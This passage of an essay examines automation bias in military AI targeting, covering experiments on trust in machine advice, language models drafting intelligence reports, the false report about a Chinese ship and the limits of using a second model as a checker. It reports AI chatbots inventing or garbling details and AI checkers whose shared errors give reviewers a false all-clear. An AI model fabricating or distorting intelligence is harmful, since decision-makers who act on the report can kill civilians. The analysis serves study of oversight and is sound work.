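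The practice scores give a rough estimate of these shared errors, assuming that first answers in the easy rounds were as good as in practice and that nobody abandoned an answer the AI agreed with. Out of 100 pieces of wrong advice, cadets' first answers would have matched 23 and they would have switched to about eight more, giving 31 wrong answers. Civilians would have matched 48 and switched to 18 more, giving 66. The true figures could be quite different, because the practice rounds had no time limit and nothing hidden.

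If the estimate is roughly right, cadets caught more of the machine's errors mainly because they were better at recognising aircraft. This skill explains 25 points of the 35-point gap between the groups, and greater resistance to bad advice explains the other ten. A commander who wants people to catch a recogniser's mistakes might then gain more from teaching them to recognise vehicles than from warning them about automation bias.

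The 45 per cent figure for "algorithm aversion" is much harder to interpret. The AI gave correct advice in only about half of the rounds, so if people had truly rejected correct advice in 45 per cent of all rounds, they would have turned down nearly all the correct advice they received. The count almost certainly includes people whose first answer was already right and who kept it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias, but the numbers don't establish this because, as they acknowledge, their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

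Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having passed extensive testing (8.5 per cent, against 4.6 per cent), and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested adviser would be sensible in real life if the testing resembled the conditions of use. In this experiment, however, the tested adviser was no more accurate, so the cadets were responding to a reassuring description.

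It's also unclear why the cadets did better. The two surveys were three years apart, the cadets earned a small amount of course credit, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, practice score and background in AI, but it rests on only 20 mistakes by cadets, and the plausible range for their error rate is about 4 to 12 per cent. The researchers compared people who had chosen and been admitted to a military academy with people who had not. They did not train anybody, so the Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes beyond the evidence.

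### Officers who trusted people more

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found no automation bias. They built a detailed replica of a real targeting system's interface and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the software or human intelligence officers.

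According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than when it came from a machine. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Participants in the Israeli research relied on the software least when many civilians might die. Some ethicists have predicted the opposite, that officers would defer to machines most when a decision is hardest to live with, because they could share the blame with the software.

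The results also seem to contradict the Israeli officers who described 20-second reviews in Gaza, but the conditions were very different. Participants in the experiment had no superior demanding more targets, and nobody had told them that the list was already approved. A reader of Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether people behaved differently because researchers were studying them, which is a fair question about any such experiment. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that if an organisation's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the organisation has made the mistake, and a test of individual bias will not detect it.

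Distrust also appears in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of how military participants received ethical advice from a robot or a human. Several people who heard from the robot objected that a computer has no moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. These comments are weak evidence about their behaviour, because people who defer to a machine may not notice it or may not want to admit it. Ethical advice also differs from a label on a vehicle, since a person may accept that a machine can recognise a tank and still think it should not advise on whether to kill the crew.

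### Labels that made no difference

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports the experiment that comes closest to checking a live video feed. In it, 81 trainee officers in Australia each watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds, seen from the position of a gunner protecting a patrol. They could move a crosshair with a mouse and click to shoot, or let the clip run out. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

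In every clip a stranger appeared near the patrol, holding either a weapon or something harmless such as a camera or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels on the objects, like those from an image recogniser. The researchers wrote the labels themselves and made half of them wrong. They measured whether the trainee made the correct decision under the rules of engagement.

The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong, so the trainees seem to have relied on what they saw for themselves. Dobos and colleagues point out that both optimists and pessimists about military AI assume soldiers will pay attention to it.

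The study was too small to rule out a useful or harmful effect. In the clearer version of the first series of clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that they could have cut the odds of a correct decision by a third or raised them by half, compared with the average clip.

Some trainees also judged poorly by eye. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that trainees in that same set of clips decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the man held a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when he held a camera, which means they shot him about seven times out of ten. Correct labels could have helped a lot there, but the data show no sign that they did. In the other series, trainees were right about 95 per cent of the time, so labels could hardly have improved their decisions.

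Ignoring the labels was still reasonable from the trainees' point of view, because they had been told that the labels could be wrong, and half were. The experiment can't show what they would have done after using a recogniser for several weeks and finding it right 95 per cent of the time.

### People who gave way to a robot

The clearest evidence of overreliance comes from two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In a simulation that left them uncertain, participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants often reversed both their identification and their decision.

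Random disagreement makes people less accurate if they were doing better than chance. Suppose someone is right about 70 of 100 targets and the robot challenges 50 of the answers at random. If that person reverses half of the challenged answers, 17 or 18 of the 25 reversals will turn a right answer into a wrong one and only 7 or 8 will correct a mistake, so the score will fall from 70 to 60.

It didn't matter whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and a more humanlike robot gained only slightly more trust than the least humanlike one. Holbrook and colleagues' results therefore give little reason to think plainer machines would solve the problem. Neither experiment tested a recogniser's box on a screen, which has no face.

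### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways that could change the result. The table sets out some of them.

| Study | When the machine's answer came | What people could check | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | After a first answer | Wings and tail, with one feature hidden in hard rounds | Changes of answer |
| Kahn and colleagues | After a first answer | Wings and tail, in easy rounds | Changes to a wrong answer, and failures to follow right advice |
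| *Black Box Warfare* | As the basis for the decision | More in the version with explanations | Approval of strikes |
| Dobos and colleagues | On the video itself | The person and the object | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| Holbrook and colleagues | After a first answer | Uncertain images | Reversed identifications and decisions |

As with the marks on X-rays, it matters whether people see the machine's answer before or after forming their own. An analyst who opens a picture with a box already drawn around a "launcher" has no earlier answer to compare with the machine's. The aircraft experiments may therefore understate how easily a label sways an analyst in the field. They could also overstate it, because a machine that openly contradicts someone gives them a new reason to doubt themselves.

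People are better able to reject a machine's errors when they can see the evidence. In the Australian clips, the object stayed in view beside its label. Holbrook and colleagues used ambiguous images, and their participants deferred to the machine. But the difference may be modest. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers only about three percentage points more often in the hard rounds, where they had less time or couldn't see one of the three features, than in the easy ones.

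High stakes made people more careful in the Israeli experiments, as one would expect. But stakes can't be the whole explanation, because Holbrook and colleagues also asked about killing and got the opposite result. No participant in any of these studies could kill anyone, so it is hard to know how much imagined deaths influenced them compared with a wish to finish the survey.

Automation bias probably also depends on who is being tested. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used people recruited through an online marketplace for quick paid tasks, who often had no knowledge of the subject or stake in it. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited them, and experts in the other studies showed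 much weaker bias when the task resembled their real work. The cadets, the Israeli personnel and the Australian trainees fit that pattern. This does not show that trained soldiers are safe from automation bias, since the Patriot crews of 2003 were also trained.

### Machines that are nearly always right

Participants in the aircraft tests and the Australian trainees both worked with a machine that was wrong half the time. No army would knowingly field software that inaccurate. A checker is more likely to face software that is right 95 or 99 times in 100 and makes errors when the checker has stopped expecting them.

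People probably do worse at catching a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when a machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This agrees with the search experiments described earlier, in which people missed rare targets far more often than common ones.

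A short experiment can hardly test how well people catch rare errors. Participants in the aircraft study each got AI advice in four or five rounds, and the advice was wrong in about two of them. If the software erred once in 100 reports, a participant would have to check about 1,000 reports to encounter ten errors. That would take 20 hours at 72 seconds per decision, the time the US Army's goal for Maven would allow.

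These studies also leave out fatigue, for the same reason. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and the Australian clips lasted about four minutes in total. An analyst near the end of an eight-hour shift has looked at far more pictures than any of these participants did, and most of those pictures were probably dull. If attention wanders more as the shift goes on, all of these studies overstate how well people check.

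Researchers knew much of this long before machine-learning systems reached the battlefield. In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings described how people who redirect missiles in flight may accept a computer's solution without looking for information that contradicts it. In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested a simulated combat identification aid, a device that queries a soldier's transponder and reports "unknown" if it gets no reply. An unknown could be an enemy or a friend with faulty equipment, the problem the Patriot crew had with the Tornado. The 24 participants relied on the aid more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was.

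That result is easy to overlook beside the newer and larger surveys, but it is more practical in one respect. Participants in the aircraft surveys learned only whether an adviser was well tested. A soldier who knows that "unknown" means an enemy 80 per cent of the time can work out how much to trust it, although the figure helps only if it holds where the soldier is fighting.

### Approving fewer strikes and catching more errors

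The Israeli experiments measured willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to spot a wrong report. An officer can be much less willing to approve a strike without being any better at spotting wrong reports.

The earlier example of 100 vehicle reports, 90 right and ten wrong, shows the difference between approving fewer reports and spotting errors. Suppose an officer who can't tell right reports from wrong ones approves 90 per cent of reports when they come from human analysts and 70 per cent when they come from software. The officer then approves nine of the ten wrong reports if they come from analysts and seven if they come from software. The number of mistaken attacks falls, but only because there are fewer attacks, and one approved report in ten is still wrong. An officer who could spot errors might approve 85 of the right reports and two of the wrong ones, so that about one approved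 report in 40 would be wrong.

General distrust of a machine still has some value if the machine performs poorly or a mistake would be very harmful. A reluctant officer will order fewer strikes on homes with people inside. But reluctance does not protect the particular family whose house the software has confused with another, unless something in the report makes the officer check again.

It is also unclear whether preferring the human source was a mistake. An officer who doesn't know either source's error rate but can question an analyst may have good reason to prefer the analyst.

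### What explanations do

According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reprinted by Schneier, features explaining the AI's recommendation reduced algorithm aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. A commenter there describes the explained version as a strike scenario with three points of source data. If this is accurate, participants saw some of the evidence as well as the conclusion, which is more than many reviewers of real target lists seem to have seen.

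Less aversion to machine recommendations is good only if the recommendations deserve more trust. An explanation improves the check if it leads officers to approve more correct reports and fewer wrong ones, but if they approve more of both, it adds to the number of mistaken attacks. The size of the gap between human and machine sources doesn't show which has happened. To find out, researchers would have to attach explanations to reports they knew to be wrong and count how many people noticed the errors.

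Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The measures that worked best made people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently.

An explanation's content probably matters more than whether one is given. A picture of the reported vehicle lets an analyst see that it is actually a tractor. A list of the suspicious calls that raised a man's score lets a reviewer see why the software marked him, but if the software mistranslated one of the calls, the list will repeat the error. An explanation drawn from the same data as the report can expose bad reasoning, but it usually won't reveal errors in that data.

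### When no alert comes

All of these studies test errors of commission, not errors of omission, which people make when no alert comes. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiment. Participants had no chance to reconsider when no advice arrived, so the researchers could not tell whether the lack of advice had reassured them.

The dangerous case is a screen on which the software has marked nine vehicles correctly and missed the tenth, because the nine boxes make it look as though the software has searched the whole picture. The Australian clips without labels come a little closer to this case, but because nothing in them was labeled, a trainee would have known that the software was off.

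This gap matters because the error the officials described at Minab was an omission. Researchers could test whether analysts catch omissions without much difficulty. They could ask analysts to search pictures in which a recogniser had left one target in ten unmarked, and compare how many of the unmarked targets they found with how many an unaided group found in the same pictures.

All of these experiments also tested people deciding alone, whereas a target in the Maven Smart System passes through at least three people. Each person might catch errors the others missed, or might spend less time checking because others are also responsible. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams, as well as tests with sergeants and mid-career officers, who are more similar than cadets to the people who now check these reports.

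## Reports written and checked by language models

In most of the experiments, people judged a label or a recommendation and could often look at a picture themselves. An officer can check the label "launcher" on part of an image by looking at that part. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can write the whole report. That report may draw on intercepted calls, satellite images and older reports, and the officer has to open those sources to check it.

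One page can also contain many separate errors. If it has 20 factual claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be right, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. The US Army's goal for Maven would allow an officer 72 seconds per decision, or less than four seconds for each claim.

Writing a report by hand is slow, but it makes an analyst fit the evidence together, and one who can't may realise that something is wrong. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) argues that worse human judgement is the deeper danger, and points to research suggesting that language models can undermine people's thinking and communication.

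### Current uses and plans

By June 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, was issuing intelligence that no person had worked on. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that these products have a standard border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He wanted commanders, the Secretary of Defense and the President to know what they were looking at, Freedberg (2025) reported. Whitworth suggested that the NGA was the first of the 18 American intelligence organisations to use such a label routinely, according to Breaking Defense.

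The label doesn't show that a language model wrote the product, because software that counts aircraft in an image and fills in a form would also qualify. NGA says on an undated page that it is still preparing to introduce generative AI, which produces text and images, with human oversight.

The evidence that Maven uses a language model is stronger. In March, Manson (2026) reported in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* that Anthropic's model Claude was one of several installed there, and that people familiar with the operations called Claude central to them. Accounts of what Claude did vary. Military Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications, while Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used it through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first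 day. A Centcom spokesman, who declined to name the AI tools in use, described a more modest role to Manson, saying that they screen incoming data and people do the higher-level analysis and verification.

"Generate" could mean that software proposed sites nobody had recorded, or that it pulled existing records from a database and put them in order. An invented target is a risk only in the first case, and an outdated record is the more obvious risk in the second. A draft legal justification would also rely on the record's description, so if a school were listed as a naval facility, a model could write a sound argument for attacking a naval facility when the actual target was a school.

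The Pentagon has since changed models. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company and the Pentagon failed to agree on terms of use. By November, the department was using models from Google and OpenAI, and Elon Musk's Grok, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that developing targets relied less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other human-led work. "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things," he said. His description is hard to reconcile with Kane and Chaudhry's account, unless people had developed most of the targets and the software mainly sorted them.

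Changing models also makes officers' experience less useful. Those who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would have to learn the same about its replacement. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of release, which Kane and Chaudhry think leaves too little time to find out how each one fails.

AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out several steps on their own, are mostly still at the planning stage. The January strategy includes an "Agent Network" to support everything from planning operations to carrying out strikes, according to *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی*, an article by the Iranian state outlet Young Journalists Club, which cautions that this is a direction for development and not proof of use. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of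 its priority AI projects. The Marine Corps is testing agents that help battalions and smaller units make decisions, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, which summarizes a US government audit.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

An analyst can have AI write a report without using Maven. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform offers military staff tools for doing research, formatting documents and analysing images, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*.

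In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it carried components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, according to CNN's sources. An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it on. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and 444's *Az amerikai hadsereg majdnem háborúba keveredett Kínával* (2026) summarises it in detail in Hungarian.

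No one examined the report closely until just before the operation, when someone found that AI had helped produce it. Some sources said that aircraft were already in the air by then.

The second use of AI added no evidence, but it probably made the error harder to notice. Officers tend to read a report in the standard format as the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. An opinion article summarised in Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* warns that an AI-assisted assessment can come to be treated as vetted intelligence as it moves up the chain of command. A label like the NGA's might have prompted an earlier check. In the breast screening study, radiologists corrected more errors when they knew who or what had marked the X-rays.

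A human check worked here, though very late. The published accounts don't explain why people looked again. The prospect of boarding a Chinese ship may have made them unusually careful, and they might not have been as careful with one more building on a list of 1,000.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot invented something or misread an ambiguous entry, as a hurried person might. One near miss also isn't enough to tell whether reports written with AI are wrong more often than others. Human analysts working without AI put the wrong building in Belgrade on a target list.

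Counting the errors would require a record of which reports and strikes involved AI, and the military doesn't always have one. Centcom first told Airwars that there was no indication that AI was used in the targeting for one fatal strike. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of 85 in which an official had said AI was used.

### How a written report misleads

An expert named Dr Bentley warned in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that language models sometimes swap digits, garble phrases or invent details. The effect of swapped digits depends on their position. If a latitude of 27.1085 degrees becomes 27.1805, the point moves eight kilometres and will probably land somewhere obviously wrong. If it becomes 27.1058, the point moves about 300 metres, perhaps to another building in the same town. A simple program that compares the report's coordinates with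 the original record would catch both errors.

Invented statements are harder to catch because there may be no original to compare them with. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models gave made-up answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions, and to up to 94 per cent of questions about things that don't exist. These figures don't give an error rate for target reports, because the benchmark dates from 2025 and a model with the relevant documents in front of it should do better than one answering from memory. But the range shows that a model's general reputation is a poor guide to its performance on a particular task.

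A summary can also lose the uncertainty in its sources. Suppose one document says that a lorry "probably" belongs to a militia, another that it "probably" visited a certain warehouse, and a third that the warehouse "probably" holds rockets. If each claim is 80 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 51 per cent. A summary that leaves out "probably" would state as fact that a militia lorry visited a warehouse holding rockets.

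Putting a number on the conclusion doesn't always help. According to the article summarised by Head Topics, President Obama's advisers looked at much the same intelligence in 2011 and disagreed about how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in the compound at Abbottabad. In the article's hypothetical example, an AI system merges their views into a probability of 63.7 per cent. This looks more precise than the advisers' estimates, but it hides their disagreement. If advisers split evenly between 25 and 95 per cent, their average is the same as if they had all said 60 per cent, but a president would want to ask the divided group what each side had seen.

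Even genuine references can mislead, because they may all repeat one original observation. A reader who opens two or three will find that they support the text and may stop checking.

### Fifteen thousand supporting items

Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI division, became CENTCOM's first adviser on AI in 2023, according to its *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023). In an interview published on the night of the November 2026 US midterm elections, he gave an example of how search results can mislead even when nothing in them is made up. The Young Journalists Club retells the example in Persian, crediting the Iranian news agency Fars. Both outlets have an interest in making American targeting look bad, but the example is sound whoever reports it.

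Someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup truck parked nearby may have a military connection. This person asks an AI system for evidence that supports the idea instead of testing it. The system returns 15,000 items within seconds, but the house may still be the wrong one.

The count of 15,000 items means little until someone runs the same search on other houses. In a district full of cameras, phones and drones, a search on an ordinary house with a truck outside might return 14,000. Suppose the search would return at least 15,000 items for 40 per cent of houses used by fighters and 35 per cent of ordinary houses. The likelihood ratio is then 0.40 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.14. If the house had a 1 per cent chance of being a military site before the search, it has about a 1.1 per cent chance afterwards.

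The request also leaves out all evidence to the contrary. Suppose there are 20 independent clues. Ten are each three times as likely if the house is a military site, and ten are three times as likely if it isn't. They cancel out, and the probability stays at 1 per cent. A report that lists only the ten supporting clues would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, making the probability appear to be 99.8 per cent. A reviewer could check every sentence and citation in that report and find them all correct.

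The analysts in Kabul did something similar by hand when they read eight hours of errands as preparations for a bombing. Software can do it in seconds, with references. It can also search for evidence that the house is an ordinary home, which would take a few more seconds. The Young Journalists Club reports that Moore, who was not arguing against AI, told Federal News Network in October that its speed should give people more time for judgement.

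### Software that checks the intelligence again

A person familiar with the matter said in the Los Angeles Times that the function Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike searches the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and for errors human reviewers may have missed. The same person said the function has already caught some anomalies.

That is encouraging, but "some anomalies" doesn't give a detection rate. Catching five of six bad records would be a very different result from catching five of 500. The public description also leaves out whether a language model does the checking, how many false alarms the function raises and which databases it can read.

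At Minab, the result of a re-review by a language model would have depended on which databases the model could read. The official target database held a consistent set of entries for a naval facility, while an analyst's 2019 remarks contradicting them were in a separate tool. The model would have needed access to both to flag the contradiction. Software is well suited to finding such remarks because it can read every note about every building on a list, which no staff could do in a few days.

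Some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public sites such as Google Maps and flag oddities for a person to examine. The Los Angeles Times reported that in June 2026 the Pentagon introduced a similar effort using AI agents. The approach is attractive because a public map has a different origin from the target record, and whoever added the school to the map had probably never seen the American database.

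A map comparison would raise many false alarms. Suppose two targets on a list of 1,000 have become schools or clinics, and the software flags both, plus 60 valid targets near a school or clinic. A person who spends ten minutes on each flag would need a little over ten hours, far less than checking all 1,000 by hand. But in 60 of the 62 cases the school or clinic would only be near the target, and a tired reviewer could easily assume the same about a target on the edge of a naval base that has itself become a school. The comparison would also miss places that nobody has mapped, including most private homes.

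The table compares two kinds of automated check on the errors described so far.

| Error in the report | Second model with the same files | Comparison with outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit in the coordinates | Should catch it, as would a simple program | May catch it if the new point is clearly a different kind of place |
| Contrary evidence left out | Can catch it if the files contain that evidence and someone asks for it | Can catch it if the evidence is public |
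| Outdated record | Misses it if every file repeats the record | Can catch it |
| Forged document | Will often miss it | Can catch it unless the forger also changed the outside data |
| Innocent errand read as part of a plot | May read it the same way | Helps only if the data explain the errand, as a list of aid offices might |

Forgery may become more common. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* predicts that adversaries will attack the data military AI relies on, and notes that AI makes it easier to produce fake images and documents in bulk. Mixing secret and public sources gives the software more to compare, but also exposes it to material an enemy can write.

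### When two models make the same mistake

A second language model can check another's reports quickly and at low cost, but the check adds less the more often the two make mistakes in the same places. In Tan and colleagues' study of AI-generated photographs, the models' errors coincided with one another's much more than with people's, so a person would be a more independent check on that task than another model. Photographs are very different from intelligence reports, however, so we can't use the study to estimate how often models' errors would coincide on reports.

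Language models may also make the same errors in text, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public writing and, inside a military network, would read many of the same files. According to the article summarised by Head Topics, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services will probably rely on the same underlying models. Their assessments could then agree without being independent. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. This allows one company's model to check another's, but it won't remove errors that come from the files.

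Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, 50 of them wrong, and a second model catches 80 per cent of the errors it has the information to detect. If it has that information for all 50, it misses ten. But if 30 of the 50 come from outdated records that both models treat as correct, it misses all 30 and catches 16 of the other 20, so 34 errors remain. Its detection rate is then 32 per cent, although a test using only copying mistakes and contradictions would have put it at 80 per cent.

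A language model that checks a report is most independent when it uses evidence that the model that wrote it didn't have, such as a recent image, a public map or notes from an unconnected system. With the same evidence, it can still help by doing a different task, such as looking for reasons why the target might be civilian. If it only judges whether the finished report matches its sources, it will mostly find mistakes made in writing the report. Using a different company's model helps catch errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that come from a false record both models accept.

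Having a second language model check a report leaves fewer mistakes than having no check, even if it makes many of the same errors as the model that wrote the report. This holds only if the people who review the report afterward work as hard as they would have without the check.

### What "no problem found" does to the reviewer

In the example, 5 per cent of the reports are wrong before the machine check. If the checker never flags a correct report and has the information to detect every error, about 1 per cent of the reports it passes are wrong. If it instead shares the 30 errors, the figure is about 3.5 per cent. A reviewer would see the same message, "no problem found", in both cases.

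That message may make the reviewer less careful. Suppose a reviewer working without the checker catches 40 per cent of the 50 errors and misses 30. With the checker that shares 30 errors, 34 reach the reviewer, who must catch at least 12 per cent of them to leave fewer than 30. If the reviewer skims because of the message and catches only 5 per cent, about 32 errors get through, slightly more than without the checker. With the better checker, only ten errors reach the reviewer, so the result improves even if the reviewer catches none.

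These percentages are invented, and nobody has published the corresponding figures for Maven. The remaining errors are also harder to catch than the original 50, because the checker has removed most of the contradictions and copying mistakes, which a reader could have noticed. Most of the errors it misses are in consistent, well-written reports based on a false record. The reviewer can detect those only by looking at something outside the report, and has less reason to look after the checker gives an all-clear.

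Maven now has a function for flagging old intelligence, so the Centcom staff who already expected it to do this have better grounds for their trust. They may therefore rely more than before on the absence of a flag, even when a crucial remark is in a system Maven can't read.

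## What law and doctrine require of verification

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital. An officer who approves a target because the software raised no flag has kept a human in the loop, but whether the officer has met this duty depends on what other checks were possible.

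### What "feasible" means

Diplomats debated the word "feasible" at length when they drafted the treaty. Lawyers usually take it to mean practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, treats this as a comparison in which a precaution is feasible if the civilian harm it prevents outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or more danger to one's own troops. Many rules of war allow no such comparison. For example, an army may never deliberately attack civilians, even if sparing them puts it at a military disadvantage.

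The five-minute search of public maps and websites described in the Minab section would take about 83 hours for 1,000 targets. If it found two schools, that would be about 42 hours of work per school. In a planned campaign, it is hard to see how one person's working week could outweigh the lives of the children in a school.

Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets applies at every stage, from deciding which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets to locating a particular one. If it covered only the first stage, lawyers could carefully establish that a factory makes weapons, and a commander could then lawfully send pilots so high that they can't tell it from similar factories nearby.

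Lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, so a mistake that kills civilians is not automatically unlawful. The inspector general who reviewed the 2021 Kabul strike found no violation of law, although all ten people killed were civilians. But *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) points out that the standard also covers what a commander should have known. Commanders who attack from a distance normally rely on intelligence staff, but they still have to assess how reliable the information is.

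In a long reporting chain, each person may act reasonably on the description they received without anyone checking whether it is accurate. A report on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, written for the UN war crimes tribunal, partly addresses this. The report says that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and must have their forces use available technical means to identify targets. A commander therefore has some responsibility for the reporting chain as well as for the final decision.

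### States outside the treaty

The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed, so the protocol binds none of the three main parties to the 2026 war. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably customary, both in wars between states and in wars with armed groups. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) treats its customary status as settled.

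Woodcock and Dorsey cite the Pentagon's law of war manual alongside Article 57, and American officials maintain that their operations comply with the law of armed conflict. The disagreement with the United States is therefore mostly about what the duty requires in a particular case. A state outside the treaty has more room to argue about this, because customary law has no single agreed wording.

### Relying on a known error rate

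If an army knows that one in ten of the targets its software proposes is wrong, does accepting the software's answer count as verifying a target?

One argument for relying on software to identify targets is that every method of identification uses signs that can mislead. Combatants are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, whatever they wear, so a soldier who fires at someone in an enemy uniform is also making an inference. Wolf argues that several weak signs may together be strong enough, and that software is not inherently more prone to error than people. Wolf considers measuring the software's error rate the first precaution an army should take. Armies have no comparable figure for human observers in war.

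The argument against relying on an error rate is that Article 57 concerns the particular person or building under attack, while an error rate describes a whole list. An officer who knows that 100 names out of 1,000 are wrong still does not know whether a particular name is one of them. Woodcock and Dorsey add that the systems, especially language models, produce statistical inferences and do not verify facts.

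The argument against relying on a low error rate is stronger when a further check could distinguish correct targets from mistaken ones. A low rate is evidence that a target is probably correct, but it doesn't justify skipping an easy check that might show otherwise. Knowing the rate can also weaken an army's legal position, because the army can no longer call deaths from mistaken targeting unforeseeable.

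Wolf compares a system that is wrong about two targets in ten with one that is wrong about one in 100. Halving the errors would prevent 100 mistakes per 1,000 targets in the first system and five in the second. An expensive improvement might therefore be compulsory for the first system and optional for the second. Wolf thinks that using a system may amount to an indiscriminate attack if its error rate is extremely high and people don't correct the errors. Neither Wolf nor the treaty gives a figure for that limit.

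### Better tools and less time

Technology can raise the legal standard, because what is feasible depends partly on the means available. In 1999, comparing every target with current maps and business listings would have taken a large staff. Software can now do much of this quickly, leaving people to examine the mismatches. A command that has such a tool and doesn't use it will find it hard to claim it did everything feasible. Völkerrechtsblog cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's argument that journalists identified the Minab school from public sources, so military staff presumably could have too. On this view, machine checks can improve compliance with the law, and the law requires more of a rich army than of one that can't afford them.

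Völkerrechtsblog also argues that commanders must assess the reliability of the software, and that having a human decision-maker isn't enough if opaque or poorly tested systems shape the decision. A commander in the middle of a campaign can't test Maven personally, so the duty is realistic only if the organisation tests the software beforehand and tells commanders where it fails.

Woodcock and Dorsey think the software is more likely to reduce verification to a formality than to improve it. In their account, people stop questioning the underlying intelligence and start approving what the system suggests. The slow steps that software removes also gave people time to doubt a target. If a very fast pace becomes normal, lawyers may come to judge what is "feasible" by that pace, and more civilian deaths will be treated as reasonable mistakes.

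According to reports, American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran war, or 52 an hour. Völkerrechtsblog gives nearly 2,000 for the first four days, or about 21 an hour. Neither figure shows how long anyone spent checking a target, because staff had prepared some targets before the war.

The two arguments differ mainly on whether an attacker may use time pressure it created to justify checking less. If it may, faster software lowers the standard by shortening the time for each check. Otherwise, the software raises the standard by freeing time for checks. The second reading is more convincing for planned attacks, which a commander can usually postpone. It fits air defence less well, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and could not postpone the decision. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that speed doesn't release armies from their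 duties. Their warning is a prediction about how people will interpret those duties, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

### The UN mission's finding on Minab

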